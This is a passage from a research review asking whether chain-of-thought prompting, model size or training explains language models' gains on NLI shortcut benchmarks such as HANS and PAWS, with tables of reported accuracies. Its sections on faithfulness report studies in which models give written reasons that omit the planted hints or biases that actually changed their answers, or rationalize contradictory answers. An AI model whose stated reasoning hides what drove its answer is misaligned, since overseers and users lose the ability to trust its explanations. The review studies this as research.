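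The method also lowered some models' scores on ordinary items. Phi-4 gained about six points on PAWS but lost ten on the ordinary Quora pairs, and Gemini-1.5-Pro lost seven on SNLI. Honda and Oka attribute the losses to the explanations, which they say pull the model away from patterns in the demonstrations that work on ordinary items. Phi-4 would also show this gain and loss if it had become more likely to answer "not a paraphrase".

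On ANLI, Honda and Oka also compared the explained demonstrations with the simplest form of chain-of-thought prompting, which keeps plain demonstrations and adds "Let's think step by step". GPT-4o did about as well with that one sentence as with an explanation in every demonstration (74.9% against 75.6% on the first part, and slightly better on the other two). A strong model thus seems to benefit from writing some reasoning before it answers and to gain little more from being shown how. When they added a request to consider why each label could be correct, GPT-4o often ignored it and produced a generic analysis, so it did need demonstrations to argue for each label. They did not run the one-sentence prompt on HANS.

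Evidence from newer models is less direct. *JustLogic* (2025) tests logical deduction with the answers true, false and uncertain. It turned out to contain an overlap cue, because the statement to be judged appears in the text only when the answer is true or false. A program that uses this cue and a few negation patterns scores 71.8% without doing any logic. Rescoring the models on items where the cue can't help widens GPT-5.5's lead over Llama3-70B from 24 points to 34, so much of Llama3-70B's score came from items the cue can solve, but very little of GPT-5.5's did. Because these are two different models, the comparison can't show whether GPT-5.5's advantage comes from writing out its reasoning or from its training.

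## The case that written reasoning leaves shortcuts in place or strengthens them

Written reasoning may only repeat the shortcut's answer at greater length, because the model that restates the premise is the same one that tends to answer "entailment" when the words match. The hope that written reasoning weakens shortcuts depends on that restatement being correct.

Wan, Jia and Li (2025), in *Unveiling Confirmation Bias in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, give a formula that makes the argument more exact. Let *x* be the question, *r* the written reasoning, *y* the answer, and *b* whatever belief about the answer the model has before it writes anything. Then

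p(*r*, *y* | *x*, *b*) = p(*r* | *x*, *b*) · p(*y* | *r*, *x*, *b*).

The belief *b* appears in both factors, so it can affect both the steps the model writes and the answer it draws from them. Reasoning corrects a shortcut only if the steps are right despite *b* and the answer follows from them. If the answer ignores the steps, the shortcut stays in place. If the heuristic shapes the steps, they add apparent support for the heuristic, and the model may answer "entailment" more often than if it had answered directly.

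### Hand-written reasoning on HANS

The main evidence for this view comes from HANS. Mueller, Webson and colleagues (2023), in *In-context Learning Generalizes, But Not Always Robustly*, tested ten models on 600 HANS items, 100 for each combination of heuristic and label. Every prompt began with eight solved examples from MNLI. Each example gave the premise, asked "Is it definitely true that [hypothesis]?", and answered yes or no.

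For the reasoning version, Mueller and colleagues added a hand-written description of sentence structure to each solved pair. For a pair about regulations that reduce emissions, the description labels "regulations" as the agent and "emissions" as the object in both sentences, and then gives the answer yes. The models wrote a similar description for each HANS item before answering. The table shows accuracy in per cent, first without reasoning and then with it.

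| Model | Entailment items | Non-entailment items | Balanced accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3 (text-davinci-001) | 56 → 99 | 82 → 2 | 69.0 → 50.5 |
| GPT-3.5 (code-davinci-002) | 92 → 97 | 81 → 59 | 86.5 → 78.0 |
| GPT-3.5 (text-davinci-002) | 72 → 97 | 91 → 57 | 81.5 → 77.0 |
| GPT-3.5 (text-davinci-003) | 97 → 100 | 70 → 48 | 83.5 → 74.0 |
| GPT-3.5-Turbo | 82 → 8 | 39 → 9 | 60.5 → 8.5 |
| GPT-4 | 97 → 97 | 64 → 58 | 80.5 → 77.5 |
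| PaLM | 98 → 99 | 60 → 55 | 79.0 → 77.0 |
| Flan-PaLM | 100 → 100 | 39 → 46 | 69.5 → 73.0 |
| Llama 2 (70B) | 94 → 98 | 68 → 51 | 81.0 → 74.5 |
| CodeLlama (34B) | 89 → 68 | 69 → 79 | 79.0 → 73.5 |

Accuracy on the non-entailed items fell for eight of the ten models, and accuracy on the entailed items rose for six. Mueller and colleagues conclude that reasoning can make models rely more on the heuristics. A stronger general tendency to answer "yes" would produce much the same pattern.

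With 300 items per label, a difference of less than about eight points could be due to chance, and the changes on non-entailed items for GPT-4, PaLM and Flan-PaLM are all within that range. GPT-3.5-Turbo scored under 10% on both halves, far below random guessing, so it probably failed to give a label in the expected form. Of the remaining models, five had clear losses on non-entailed items and one, CodeLlama, had a clear gain, but it lost twice as much on entailed items.

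The losses also differ by heuristic. On the non-entailed overlap items, eight of the ten models still scored at least 84% with reasoning. The largest losses were on the constituent items, where text-davinci-002 fell from 88% to 38%, text-davinci-003 from 61% to 11% and GPT-4 from 49% to 35%. Yuan and colleagues found that GPT-4 improved on items of this kind, but they used a different prompt with no demonstrations.

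The form of the hand-written reasoning may explain why performance dropped most on the constituent items. For the pair "If the artist slept, the actor ran" and "The artist slept", a description that lists subjects, verbs and objects will record the artist as the subject of "slept" in both sentences, so the two match perfectly. It leaves out "if", the word that decides the label. In the demonstrations, matching roles also lead to the answer yes, so a model could follow them closely and still apply the constituent heuristic.

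Mueller and colleagues print one output with errors in the reasoning steps. The premise is "The lawyer was advised by the actor", and the hypothesis is "The lawyer advised the actor". The model correctly named the lawyer as the subject of the premise, but it named the actor as the subject of the hypothesis, swapped the two sentences' verbs, and answered yes. This description gives the sentences different subjects, so it hardly supports that answer. A correct description might not have helped either, because the lawyer is the grammatical subject of both sentences but does the advising only in the hypothesis.

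### Structure against word position

The same paper has two tasks in which the model rewrites a sentence instead of choosing a label. In question formation, the model turns a statement into a yes/no question. The demonstrations use statements such as "The yaks near my salamanders have amused your unicorn", in which the first auxiliary verb is also the main one. A model can therefore form the right question by moving either the main auxiliary or the first auxiliary to the front.

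Other test items separate the two rules. The correct question form of "My zebras that have admired the newt haven't observed the peacocks" is "Haven't my zebras that have admired the newt observed the peacocks?" A model that goes by position will move "have" instead. It would score 100% on items like the demonstrations and 0% on these. The second task, changing past tense to present, works the same way because the verb must agree with its subject and not with the nearest noun.

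Mueller and colleagues tried two kinds of reasoning on these tasks. One described the sentence structure in words, and the other used Python code to store each part of the sentence in a named variable and then assemble the answer. In question formation, reasoning tended to raise accuracy on familiar items but not on items that separate structure from position. In the tense task, verbal reasoning lowered accuracy about equally on both kinds of item, while code-style reasoning lowered it only on those that separate structure from position. Someone who tested only familiar items could pick a reasoning prompt that doesn't improve accuracy on the harder ones, or even lowers it.

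GPT-4 and code-davinci-002 were again exceptions. They did best on these tasks, and code-style reasoning seems to have helped them. The wording of that reasoning mattered, at least for code-davinci-002. With meaningful variable names such as "main_subject", both models scored about 97%. When Mueller and colleagues replaced the names with invented words such as "wug", code-davinci-002 dropped to 76%, but GPT-4 only to 96%.

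Most errors in question formation came from an unexpected shortcut. The models moved whichever auxiliary was not negated, "have" rather than "haven't", regardless of its position in the sentence. Half the verbs in the demonstrations were negated, so the models can't have learned this rule from the prompt. Mueller and colleagues suspect that the models learned to prefer common forms during training, which would make this an "instinctive" shortcut in Song and colleagues' terms.

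Models trained on a lot of code did better on both rewriting tasks, and size explained less of the variation. On HANS, training on code gave no consistent advantage.

### Whether answers follow the stated steps

A model could score low because it reasoned badly and answered accordingly, or because it reasoned well but gave an answer that didn't match its reasoning. Mueller and colleagues could check which had happened by using the code-style prompts, where each variable records one claim about the sentence. Reasoning accuracy is the share of these claims that are correct. Faithfulness is how often the final sentence agrees with them, whether or not they are correct. For example, if a model stores "The salamanders" as the main subject, a question that begins "Have the salamanders" is faithful on that point, while one that begins "Have the yaks" is not.

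Across models, the accuracy of the steps and the faithfulness of the answers to those steps had a rank correlation of 0.87, so models with less accurate steps also tended to give answers that departed more from them. Each measure also had a rank correlation of 0.71 with accuracy on the items that separate structure from position. These results are a reason to doubt that reasoning will rescue a weak model. But a correlation across a handful of models can't show that better steps cause better answers, and Mueller and colleagues leave that question open. They also measured faithfulness only on the rewriting tasks, so we don't know how often the HANS answers followed from the descriptions before them.

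Jia and Mu (2026), in *From Decorative to Load-Bearing*, tested directly whether a model's answer depends on its written reasoning. They took problems that Gemma-2-9B, a Google model with 9 billion parameters, had solved correctly, altered one step of its reasoning, deleted everything after that step and had the model continue. On GSM8K, a set of school arithmetic problems that Gemma mostly gets right, only 3.9% of the continuations ended in a wrong answer. On BIG-Bench Hard, a collection of difficult reasoning tasks on which its accuracy is 58%, 40.9% did. The two sets received different kinds of alteration, but this doesn't explain the gap, because the GSM8K figure was still only 6.5% when Jia and Mu used the verbal alterations there too.

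In *Reasoning Theater*, Boppana, Ma and colleagues (2026) studied much larger models trained to reason, DeepSeek-R1 and OpenAI's GPT-OSS 120B. On easy recall questions, they could read the final answer from the model's internal activity long before the written text revealed it. Stopping the reasoning early cut the text by up to 80% with similar accuracy. On difficult science questions, however, they found signs of genuine reasoning.

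If this carries over to HANS, written steps would make little difference on items that are easy for the model, and it would get them right or wrong for the same reasons as without the steps. On items that are hard for the model, a wrong step would often lead to a wrong answer. But neither study included NLI items, and an answer that forms early doesn't necessarily come from a shortcut.

### Caveats about the HANS experiment

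Mueller and colleagues accept that further tuning of the prompts might give better results. They chose their formats for the rewriting tasks by accuracy on training examples, where the positional rule also works, so this method could not favour prompts that teach structure. They also can't tell whether the errors reflect poor knowledge of syntax, a preference for surface features or a general weakness at learning from demonstrations, and they can't rule out that some models had seen the rewriting data in training.

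No one appears to have published a repeat of the experiment with models from 2025 or 2026. *The Dog the Cat Chased Stumped the Model* (2025) reports a related test on deeply nested sentences, in which thinking modes raised accuracy but models still made many errors.

### Beliefs that come before the reasoning

Wan and colleagues looked for the effect of *b* in three models with 7 or 8 billion parameters, estimating *b* from the probabilities each model gave the answer options when it answered without reasoning. Their most detailed analysis covers Mistral-7B on commonsense questions. When the model was confident before reasoning, its reasoning was shorter, focused more on the favoured answer and less on rejecting the others, and more often supported the original answer. Confident wrong answers tended to stay wrong. The more confident the model was in a wrong answer, the more of its errors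 came from the reasoning steps rather than from drawing an answer from those steps.

Overall, reasoning lowered Mistral's accuracy on the commonsense questions from 71.1% to 69.0% but raised it on algebra problems from 21.7% to 34.3%. A non-entailed HANS item with complete word overlap might well make a model confident in a wrong answer, as the commonsense questions did. But a HANS premise contains everything the model needs, and when Wan and colleagues supplied the relevant facts for another set of questions, two of the three models gained more from reasoning than they had without the facts. Their evidence is also mostly correlational, and questions that a model is confident about may differ from the rest in other ways.

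*How Does Unfaithful Reasoning Emerge from Autoregressive Training?* (2026) controls the cue more tightly by training models on artificial arithmetic problems. In some problems, the value of one number correlates directly with the solution. Throughout training, the models skipped steps more often on these problems than on the full test set.

The study closest to the yes/no format of HANS uses ordinary factual questions. In *Chain-of-Thought Reasoning in the Wild Is Not Always Faithful*, Arcuschin, Janiak and colleagues (2025) asked 15 models whether X is larger, later or further south than Y, and separately asked the same question with X and Y swapped, so one answer must be yes and the other no. They counted a pair as unfaithful when accuracy on its two questions differed by at least 50 percentage points, the model favoured yes or no across the group of questions the pair belonged to, and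 the errors matched that preference.

Gemini 2.5 Flash, for example, answered no to two opposite questions, with reasoning that looks plausible in each case when read alone. It answered that the Ajay River in India is not south of a salt flat in Argentina, with the reasoning that India is in the northern hemisphere. When asked whether the salt flat is south of the river, it also answered no, this time with the reasoning that places on different continents have no meaningful north–south relation.

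The share of unfaithful pairs was 13.5% for GPT-4o-mini, 0.37% for DeepSeek-R1 and 0.04% for Claude 3.7 Sonnet in thinking mode. Arcuschin and colleagues could also partly predict the bias from the model's internal state before the reasoning began. They acknowledge that a change of wording might instead lead the model to recall different facts. The low rates for models trained to reason are evidence against such rationalization being common in them, at least on questions of this kind.

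### Explanations that leave out the cue

A reader would not notice a shortcut that the written reasoning never mentioned. In *Language Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2023), Turpin, Michael and colleagues planted cues in prompts, such as a suggested answer. The cues changed the answers of models such as GPT-3.5, and the step-by-step explanations gave reasons for the new answers without mentioning the cues.

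Chua and Evans (2025), in *Are DeepSeek R1 And Other Reasoning Models More Faithful?*, repeated the test on models trained to reason. They asked multiple-choice questions with and without a sentence saying that a Stanford professor favours a particular option. When a model switched to that option, another model judged whether its reasoning described the sentence as an influence. DeepSeek-R1's reasoning did so in 59% of these cases, compared with 7% for DeepSeek's non-reasoning model.

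One of their other cues works more like an NLI shortcut, because the model has to learn it from the demonstrations. A black square marks the correct option in every solved example, then marks an option that may be wrong in the new question. DeepSeek-R1 reported being influenced by the square only 25% of the time. When the user expressed doubt by asking "Are you sure?", all the models reported the influence very rarely, if at all.

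Later estimates of how often models acknowledge hints vary widely and mean little without the details of the test. Young (2026), in *Lie to Me*, tested 12 open-weight (downloadable) reasoning models with six kinds of hint. The models acknowledged the hints that changed their answers between 39.7% and 89.9% of the time. DeepSeek-R1's rate was 74.8%, compared with 39% in an earlier study by Chen and colleagues that Young set out to extend. Young attributes the gap to more explicit hints, a broader definition of acknowledgment and possible changes to the model. The choice of judge also matters, since two ways of scoring Young's responses gave overall rates of 69.7% and 82.6%.

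### From planted hints to overlapping words

Word overlap, unlike a professor's opinion, isn't stated by any phrase in the prompt. The most similar of Young's hints puts the target option first and adds no text. This hint changed only 186 answers, and Young left it out of the comparison, partly because a classifier that looks for words can't detect it.

Evidence on less explicit cues suggests that models would mention word overlap less often than a planted hint. *Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness of Reasoning Models* (Gema, Rajani and colleagues, 2026) gave 15 open-weight models information about a user's preferences, either in a plain summary or in raw material, such as emails, that only implied them. When an answer followed the preference, every model was less likely to record the decision to do so in its reasoning if the preference was only implied. However, these cues concern opinions and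 expertise, and there may be reasons to adapt to a user that don't apply to favouring sentences with matching words.

Ordinary details can also change a model's decision without appearing in the reasons it gives. In *Biases in the Blind Spot* (Arcuschin, Chanin and colleagues, 2026), Claude Sonnet 4 approved loan applications 3.7 percentage points more often when they mentioned a minority religion. It cited religion in only 12.4% of the cases where the mention changed its decision. This effect is far smaller than the gaps on HANS.

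*Verbosity Tradeoffs and the Impact of Scale* (Siegel, Heess and colleagues, 2025) provides the most direct evidence for NLI itself. The researchers inserted random adjectives and adverbs into SNLI pairs. In one pair, the premise describes an older man sweeping the ground and another person entering a building, and the hypothesis is that the older man is outdoors. Qwen2.5-72B gave "neutral" a probability of 99.8%. Changing "building" to "greyish building" led it to give "entailment" 93.8%. It explained that sweeping the ground implies being outdoors and did not mention the new word. Such flips were rare, and larger models' explanations were better at picking out the words that mattered.

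Siegel and colleagues also point out that a model can pass the simplest version of this test by repeating the whole input, since the important word then always appears in the explanation. This is a particular problem for NLI, where good reasoning often begins by restating both sentences. Word overlap also gives the test no single word to look for. A model can notice the overlap, work out the grammar correctly and have no reason to mention the overlap. *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?* (2025) argues more generally that reasoning can be faithful without mentioning a hint.

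When a model leaves a cue out of its written reasoning, that also doesn't show that reasoning made the cue's effect stronger. Chua and Evans, Young, and Gema and colleagues always had their models reason, both with and without the cue, so their results can't show whether the cues would have changed fewer answers if the models had replied directly.

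## The case that model size and training explain the gains

Large models may no longer rely on these shortcuts, even without written reasoning. BERT's balanced accuracy on HANS was 55% in 2019, while GPT-4o got 88% in Honda and Oka's experiment with demonstrations that included no explanations. On this view, a model with enough parameters and training works out who did what to whom as it processes the sentence, so it can give the right label immediately. Written steps would then add little, and researchers who tested new models only with reasoning could credit the reasoning for something the models could already do.

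A model's size is its number of parameters. Its training is everything that sets their values: the amount and kind of text in pretraining, any fine-tuning on a task, and instruction tuning, in which developers train a model to follow written requests. New models usually differ from old ones in both size and training, so the most useful experiments change one and keep the other fixed.

### Larger models and longer fine-tuning

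Bandel, Goldberg and Elazar (2022), in *Lexical Generalization Improves with Larger Models and Longer Training*, varied both model size and the amount of training. They fine-tuned BERT and RoBERTa on MNLI and tested them on the lexical-overlap part of HANS. RoBERTa has nearly the same design as BERT but had much more pretraining. Each model comes in a base version with a little over 100 million parameters and a large version with about 350 million. Bandel and colleagues fine-tuned every version six times and reported the median, which guards against lucky runs like those McCoy and colleagues found among their 100 copies of BERT. They tested each model after one pass through the training data and after six.

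They measured reliance on overlap as the gap between the two halves of the test:

HEUR = accuracy on entailment items − accuracy on non-entailment items.

A model that always answers "entailment" has a HEUR of 100. The table gives their results in per cent, with balanced accuracy added.

| Model | Passes | MNLI | Entailment | Non-entailment | HEUR | Balanced |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT-base | 1 | 83.8 | 97.3 | 3.6 | 93.7 | 50.5 |
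| BERT-base | 6 | 84.5 | 62.0 | 43.5 | 18.5 | 52.8 |
| BERT-large | 1 | 84.9 | 91.1 | 27.6 | 63.5 | 59.4 |
| BERT-large | 6 | 85.8 | 82.6 | 68.0 | 14.6 | 75.3 |
| RoBERTa-base | 1 | 85.9 | 99.4 | 9.7 | 89.7 | 54.6 |
| RoBERTa-base | 6 | 87.1 | 98.0 | 76.8 | 21.2 | 87.4 |
| RoBERTa-large | 1 | 87.8 | 99.8 | 81.4 | 18.4 | 90.6 |
| RoBERTa-large | 6 | 89.3 | 99.6 | 92.4 | 4.2 | 96.0 |

Larger models did better on the non-entailed overlap items, and so did models with more fine-tuning. Between its first and sixth pass over the fine-tuning data, RoBERTa-base gained 67 points on these items but only about one point on MNLI. Bandel and colleagues conclude that models start relying on the overlap heuristic early in fine-tuning and stop later, while their standard test scores hardly change.

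HEUR can mislead, however. After six passes, BERT-base had a lower HEUR than RoBERTa-base, which made it look less dependent on overlap, but its balanced accuracy was only 53%. It had stopped favouring "entailment" but, unlike the other three models, had not learned to tell the two kinds of item apart.

The table also helps separate the effect of size from that of pretraining. RoBERTa-base has about a third as many parameters as BERT-large and still beats it by 12 points after six passes. *Generalization in NLI* (2021) reports the same ordering and finds that large versions consistently beat base versions within each family, though it warns that a single copy of each model may not be representative. Both findings support the broader claim, but they suggest that more pretraining can make up for a smaller model.

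Bandel and colleagues suspect that the advantage of large models begins in pretraining. They took 3,000 sentences that the models had not seen and sorted them by the probability that a group of language models assigned them. They then compared the models' perplexity, which is lower when a model predicts text better. RoBERTa-large's perplexity was 8% lower than RoBERTa-base's on probable sentences and 33% lower on improbable ones. For BERT, the corresponding figures were 4% and 15%. Larger models may therefore be better at learning from rare cases, such as the few MNLI pairs that contradict the overlap heuristic, but the experiment doesn't show that better prediction of improbable sentences causes the gains on HANS.

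Better training can also improve a small model without making it larger. In *UNMASK* (2026), an ordinary BERT-base still scores 52% on HANS and under 10% on the non-entailed overlap items, much as in 2019. A training method that finds shortcuts in the data and reduces their influence raises those scores to 64% and 54%.

Bandel and colleagues tested only the overlap heuristic on HANS and say that their results don't support broader claims. They found much less progress on PAWS, the paraphrase test. Their best model, ELECTRA-large, another model of BERT's generation, recognized 94% of the paraphrases but only 42% of the non-paraphrases. RoBERTa-large got 24% of the non-paraphrases right after six passes and RoBERTa-base 22%. *An Empirical Study on Robustness to Spurious Correlations using Pre-trained Language Models* (Tu, Lalwani and colleagues, 2020) also found no benefit from size on PAWS,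 where the large version scored 39.5% overall and the base version 42.6%.

### Megatron-Turing and the choice of demonstrations

Smith, Patwary and colleagues (2022) tested a much larger model, Microsoft and NVIDIA's Megatron-Turing, which has 530 billion parameters. In *Using DeepSpeed and Megatron to Train Megatron-Turing NLG 530B*, they ran it on HANS with no fine-tuning and no written reasoning. They turned each item into a question and compared the probabilities the model gave to "True" and "False". They compared the model with GPT-2, which has 1.5 billion parameters.

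| Model | No demonstrations | One | Several |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | 54.8 | 49.9 | 49.8 |
| Megatron-Turing | 51.6 | 60.0 | 73.2 |

Without demonstrations, Megatron-Turing did no better than GPT-2, despite being 350 times the size. With demonstrations, it gained more than 20 points, while GPT-2 stayed at chance. Smith and colleagues also tested versions of Megatron-Turing saved at different points in pretraining, and later versions did better. These versions all have the same number of parameters, so this comparison, unlike the one with GPT-2, isolates the amount of training.

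Smith and colleagues then examined the effect of the demonstrations. The first two mostly taught the format. They raised the combined probability of the two permitted answers from 70% to 100% and corrected a strong initial preference for one label. Most of the saved versions performed best with two demonstrations, and only the one trained the longest, on 270 billion tokens (pieces of words), benefited from many more.

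The content of the demonstrations mattered too. HANS has 30 grammatical constructions, and in the main experiment Smith and colleagues never used a demonstration with the same construction as the test item. When they lifted this restriction, accuracy rose substantially as they added demonstrations. They conclude that prompting doesn't automatically avoid overfitting to a narrow set of examples, although people had hoped it would.

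The model also answered "non-entailment" more often when more of the demonstrations had that label. With two demonstrations, using only entailment examples raised accuracy from 70.2% to 73%. Smith and colleagues reached 78.6% by adding demonstrations and changing how probable a label had to be before the model gave it. Changing that cut-off gives the model no new information about a sentence, so its probabilities must have separated the items better than its answers did. This supports the idea that large models have learned more grammar than their answers reflect, but it also means that a HANS score depends partly on the prompt.

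Yuan and colleagues report a similar effect for GPT-3.5-Turbo. The table gives balanced accuracy without written reasoning on the three HANS sets of the Shortcut Suite.

| Demonstrations | Overlap | Subsequence | Constituent |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 76.7 | 58.5 | 53.9 |
| From MNLI | 66.0 | 57.3 | 53.0 |
| From the shortcut set itself | 88.3 | 69.0 | 58.7 |

Yuan and colleagues write that the model still does worse with the shortcut-set demonstrations than with none, and infer that biases from pretraining outweigh the demonstrations' help. But the model does worse only on the non-entailed subsequence and constituent items. When entailed and non-entailed items are counted together, the matching demonstrations gave the best score on all three sets.

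Models can also learn the wrong rule from demonstrations. *DecodingTrust* (2023) reports tests in which every demonstration of a HANS construction had the same label. These demonstrations misled GPT-3.5 more easily than GPT-4, which fits the view that stronger models resist shortcuts better. But for one construction, demonstrations labelled "non-entailment" made GPT-4's answers totally biased.

### Size with the amount of text held constant

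*Lost in Inference* (Madaan, Esiobu and colleagues, 2024) provides a better test of size. It compares three Llama 3.1 base models, which have had no instruction tuning, with 8, 70 and 405 billion parameters, all trained on the same amount of text. It takes the answer letter to which each model gave the highest probability, so there was no room for written reasoning.

All three models did poorly on HANS without demonstrations, but the larger models were more accurate when given them. Contamination, where test items leak into the training text, is an unlikely explanation. Madaan and colleagues searched the training data of two models of their own for eight-token sequences shared with the test items, and found almost none from HANS.

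Madaan and colleagues trained two models, with 8 and 70 billion parameters, from scratch on two trillion tokens. The larger one began to outperform the smaller one early in training, and the smaller one never rose above chance on HANS. Meta's finished 8-billion-parameter model does better, so they infer that a model this small improves late in pretraining. If so, a smaller model can learn the same thing but needs more text.

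This is the strongest evidence that size itself matters, although training on the same amount of text takes a 70-billion-parameter model nearly nine times as much computation as an 8-billion-parameter one.

A very small model may not catch up. *Fine-Grained Analysis of Shared Syntactic Mechanisms in Language Models* (2026) tests Gemma 3 1B, a recent instruction-tuned model with one billion parameters, on HANS with similar demonstrations and reports 52.3% accuracy. Strengthening the parts of the network that link a displaced phrase to its verb, as in "the banker who the tourists saw", raises accuracy to 54.9%. This small gain came from better use of grammatical information already in the model, without any reasoning text.

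### Large models that did no better

Model size alone does not seem to be enough, since GPT-3 scored slightly lower on HANS than the much smaller RoBERTa-large. In *Prompting GPT-3 To Be Reliable* (Si, Gan and colleagues, 2022), GPT-3 (code-davinci-002) scored 75.3% when prompted with 16 demonstrations from MNLI. RoBERTa-large, which has 354 million parameters and was fine-tuned on all of MNLI, scored 77.1%.

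GPT-3 was at a disadvantage because it was given only 16 labelled pairs, while RoBERTa was trained on hundreds of thousands. It scored much lower on MNLI itself (77.6% against 89.1%), so it lost only two points in moving to HANS, compared with RoBERTa's 12. Si and colleagues therefore consider GPT-3 more robust, but a small drop from a low starting score doesn't mean that it solved the test.

GPT-3's balanced accuracy also varied by heuristic, from 92% on overlap items to 69% on subsequence items and 65% on constituent items. It got only 42% of the non-entailed constituent items right. Evidence that large models no longer rely on the overlap heuristic therefore doesn't extend to the subsequence and constituent heuristics, which Bandel and colleagues did not test.

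The prompt may matter as much as the model. Mueller and colleagues tested the same code-davinci-002, also with MNLI demonstrations and no reasoning, and their figures work out to a balanced accuracy of 86.5%. They used eight demonstrations instead of 16, a different question and a smaller sample of items. The results differ by 11 points with the same model, which is more than most of the gains that researchers attribute to size or reasoning.

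The pattern looks reversed on PAWS, where GPT-3 scores 73.7% and RoBERTa 39.5%. But always answering "not a paraphrase" would score about 69%, and Si and colleagues don't report accuracy for each label, so part of GPT-3's lead may come from giving that answer more often. GPT-3 wasn't giving that answer indiscriminately, since it scored 83.5% on ordinary Quora pairs with the same prompt.

Other versions of GPT-3 did far worse on PAWS. The 175-billion-parameter text-davinci-001 scored 42.4%, and the 6.7-billion-parameter text-curie-001 scored 32.1%. If code-davinci-002 is the same size as text-davinci-001, as the shared name suggests, most of the 31-point gap between them came from training.

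The Shortcut Suite contains a more direct challenge. Yuan and colleagues describe "inverse scaling" in the LLaMA2 chat models, meaning that larger versions rely more on shortcuts when they answer without reasoning. They base this mainly on accuracy on the non-entailed items. Balanced accuracy gives a different impression:

| LLaMA2-Chat | Overlap, zero-shot | Subsequence, zero-shot | Constituent, zero-shot | Overlap, few-shot | Subsequence, few-shot | Constituent, few-shot |
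|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7B | 58.5 | 59.6 | 43.0 | 70.9 | 56.4 | 44.5 |
| 13B | 70.6 | 52.9 | 48.4 | 73.0 | 49.9 | 52.3 |
| 70B | 53.8 | 57.7 | 56.4 | 51.8 | 51.5 | 50.6 |

Without demonstrations, a different model size did best on each heuristic, so there was no consistent trend with size. With MNLI demonstrations, the 70-billion-parameter model answered "entailment" almost every time, which lowered its score on the overlap items by about 20 points. This is a failure of a larger model, but most of the other scores were near chance at every size and had little room to fall.

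Newer training made a much bigger difference than size in these runs. Without demonstrations or reasoning, Llama 3 8B averaged 71.5% over the three HANS sets, while LLaMA2 70B, a previous-generation model with about nine times as many parameters, averaged 56%. Mistral-7B, from a different company, averaged 68%. These scores don't show whether Llama 3's gain over LLaMA2 came from more text, better text or different instruction tuning.

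*Understanding Syllogistic Reasoning in LLMs from Formal and Natural Language Perspectives* (2025) also attributes differences between models more to architecture and training than to size. On its logic problems, GPT-OSS-20B is among the top models, while an 80-billion-parameter Qwen3 model without thinking mode scores 79.4%. That comparison mixes models that write out their reasoning with models that don't, and the problems are not HANS items.

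### When more training does not help

Other experiments show that the benefit of longer training, which Bandel and colleagues emphasize, depends on the training data. In *Generalization in NLI*, RoBERTa-large did well on both MNLI and HANS after training on about a quarter of MNLI, made up of pairs that were hard for the model. Adding a further 13% of the data, made up of more typical pairs, eliminated this success on HANS. The paper found no subset that worked for BERT-base, so selecting the data helped only the stronger model.

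In *Does Training on Synthetic Data Make Models Less Robust?*, Zhang and Pavlick (2025) fine-tuned Llama-2-7B on between 0 and 391,722 MNLI pairs. They then trained each version further on 18,000 to 73,000 pairs, either from MNLI or written by a second copy of Llama-2-7B trained to produce them. They expected the machine-written pairs to strengthen the overlap heuristic. In those pairs, 3.9% of the entailed hypotheses used only words from the premise, compared with 1.6% in MNLI. But among pairs with complete overlap, about the same share were entailed, roughly 92% compared with 90%.

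The effect on HANS was inconsistent. The expected pattern, with MNLI scores rising as HANS scores fell, appeared clearly only for the version that had started with 20,000 pairs. Real MNLI pairs usually raised HANS scores more, or lowered them less, than machine-written ones. Further training on either kind of pair did not reliably remove the heuristic. When Zhang and Pavlick selected pairs so that complete overlap appeared only with the entailment label, accuracy on the non-entailed overlap items fell towards zero. A seven-billion-parameter model can evidently still learn the shortcut if it works on the training data.

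*Task-Level Natural Language Priors as Learning Signals for Low-Resource LLM Training* (Gao, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) reports a similar result in newer models. Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen 2.5 7B, fine-tuned on a small part of MNLI, both reached about 92% on ordinary MNLI items. On HANS they got over 99% of the entailed items right but only 39% and 45% of the non-entailed ones. Their overall HANS scores, 69.6% and 72.2%, are below that of RoBERTa-large, which has about a twentieth as many parameters.

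Gao and colleagues then added two written descriptions, one of the right approach and one of a tempting wrong approach. They trained the models to predict the correct label after the first description and, with less weight, to avoid predicting it after the second. Accuracy rose to 47.5% and 50.3% on the non-entailed items and hardly changed on the entailed ones. The descriptions were absent at test time, so the gain came from what the models had learned in training.

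### Llama 3 with and without reasoning

The Shortcut Suite also lets us compare the effects of model size and written reasoning within one model family. Yuan and colleagues tested the instruction-tuned Llama 3 models with 8 billion and 70 billion parameters, without demonstrations. The table shows their results converted to balanced accuracy.

| HANS set | 8B, no reasoning | 70B, no reasoning | 8B, reasoning | 70B, reasoning |
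|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lexical overlap | 86.8 | 95.6 | 79.8 | 89.2 |
| Subsequence | 68.3 | 69.8 | 61.3 | 76.1 |
| Constituent | 59.6 | 47.5 | 67.0 | 60.1 |
| Average | 71.5 | 71.0 | 69.4 | 75.1 |

On overlap items, the larger model scores about nine points higher with or without reasoning, and reasoning lowers both models' scores by six or seven points. This is what we would expect if model size explained the gains. But on constituent items, the larger model scores lower with or without reasoning, and reasoning improves both models' scores.

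On the subsequence items, the effect of reasoning depends on model size. Without reasoning, the two models' scores differ by only 1.5 points. Reasoning lowers the smaller model's score by seven points and raises the larger one's by six, which widens the gap to almost 15. A plausible explanation is that the larger model restates these premises correctly more often, while the smaller one introduces errors, but Yuan and colleagues did not check this.

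The averages follow the same pattern. Using the larger model without reasoning changes the score by less than a point, and adding reasoning to the smaller model lowers it by two points. Doing both raises it by three to four points. The experiment therefore doesn't fit either the view that size makes reasoning unnecessary or the view that reasoning helps any model.

These are single runs with one wording for each prompt, and the items in each set come from only ten templates, so small differences mean little. In all six comparisons, reasoning also lowered accuracy on the entailed items and raised it on the non-entailed ones, so much of its effect was to make the models answer "entailment" less often. For example, the 70-billion-parameter model's score on the non-entailed constituent items rose from 11.1% to 71.6%, while its score on the entailed ones fell from 83.9% to 48.5%.

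### Comparisons across model families

Comparing models from different families can't show how much size contributes. GPT-4 and LLaMA2-7B differ in their training text, the share of it that is code, their instruction tuning and probably much else that their developers haven't published, including GPT-4's size. Larger models also tend to be newer and more carefully trained, so a graph of HANS scores against size would show the combined effect of all these differences. Code may well be one cause, since Mueller and colleagues found that, on their rewriting tasks, training on code explained more of the variation between models than size did, though its advantage was less consistent on HANS.

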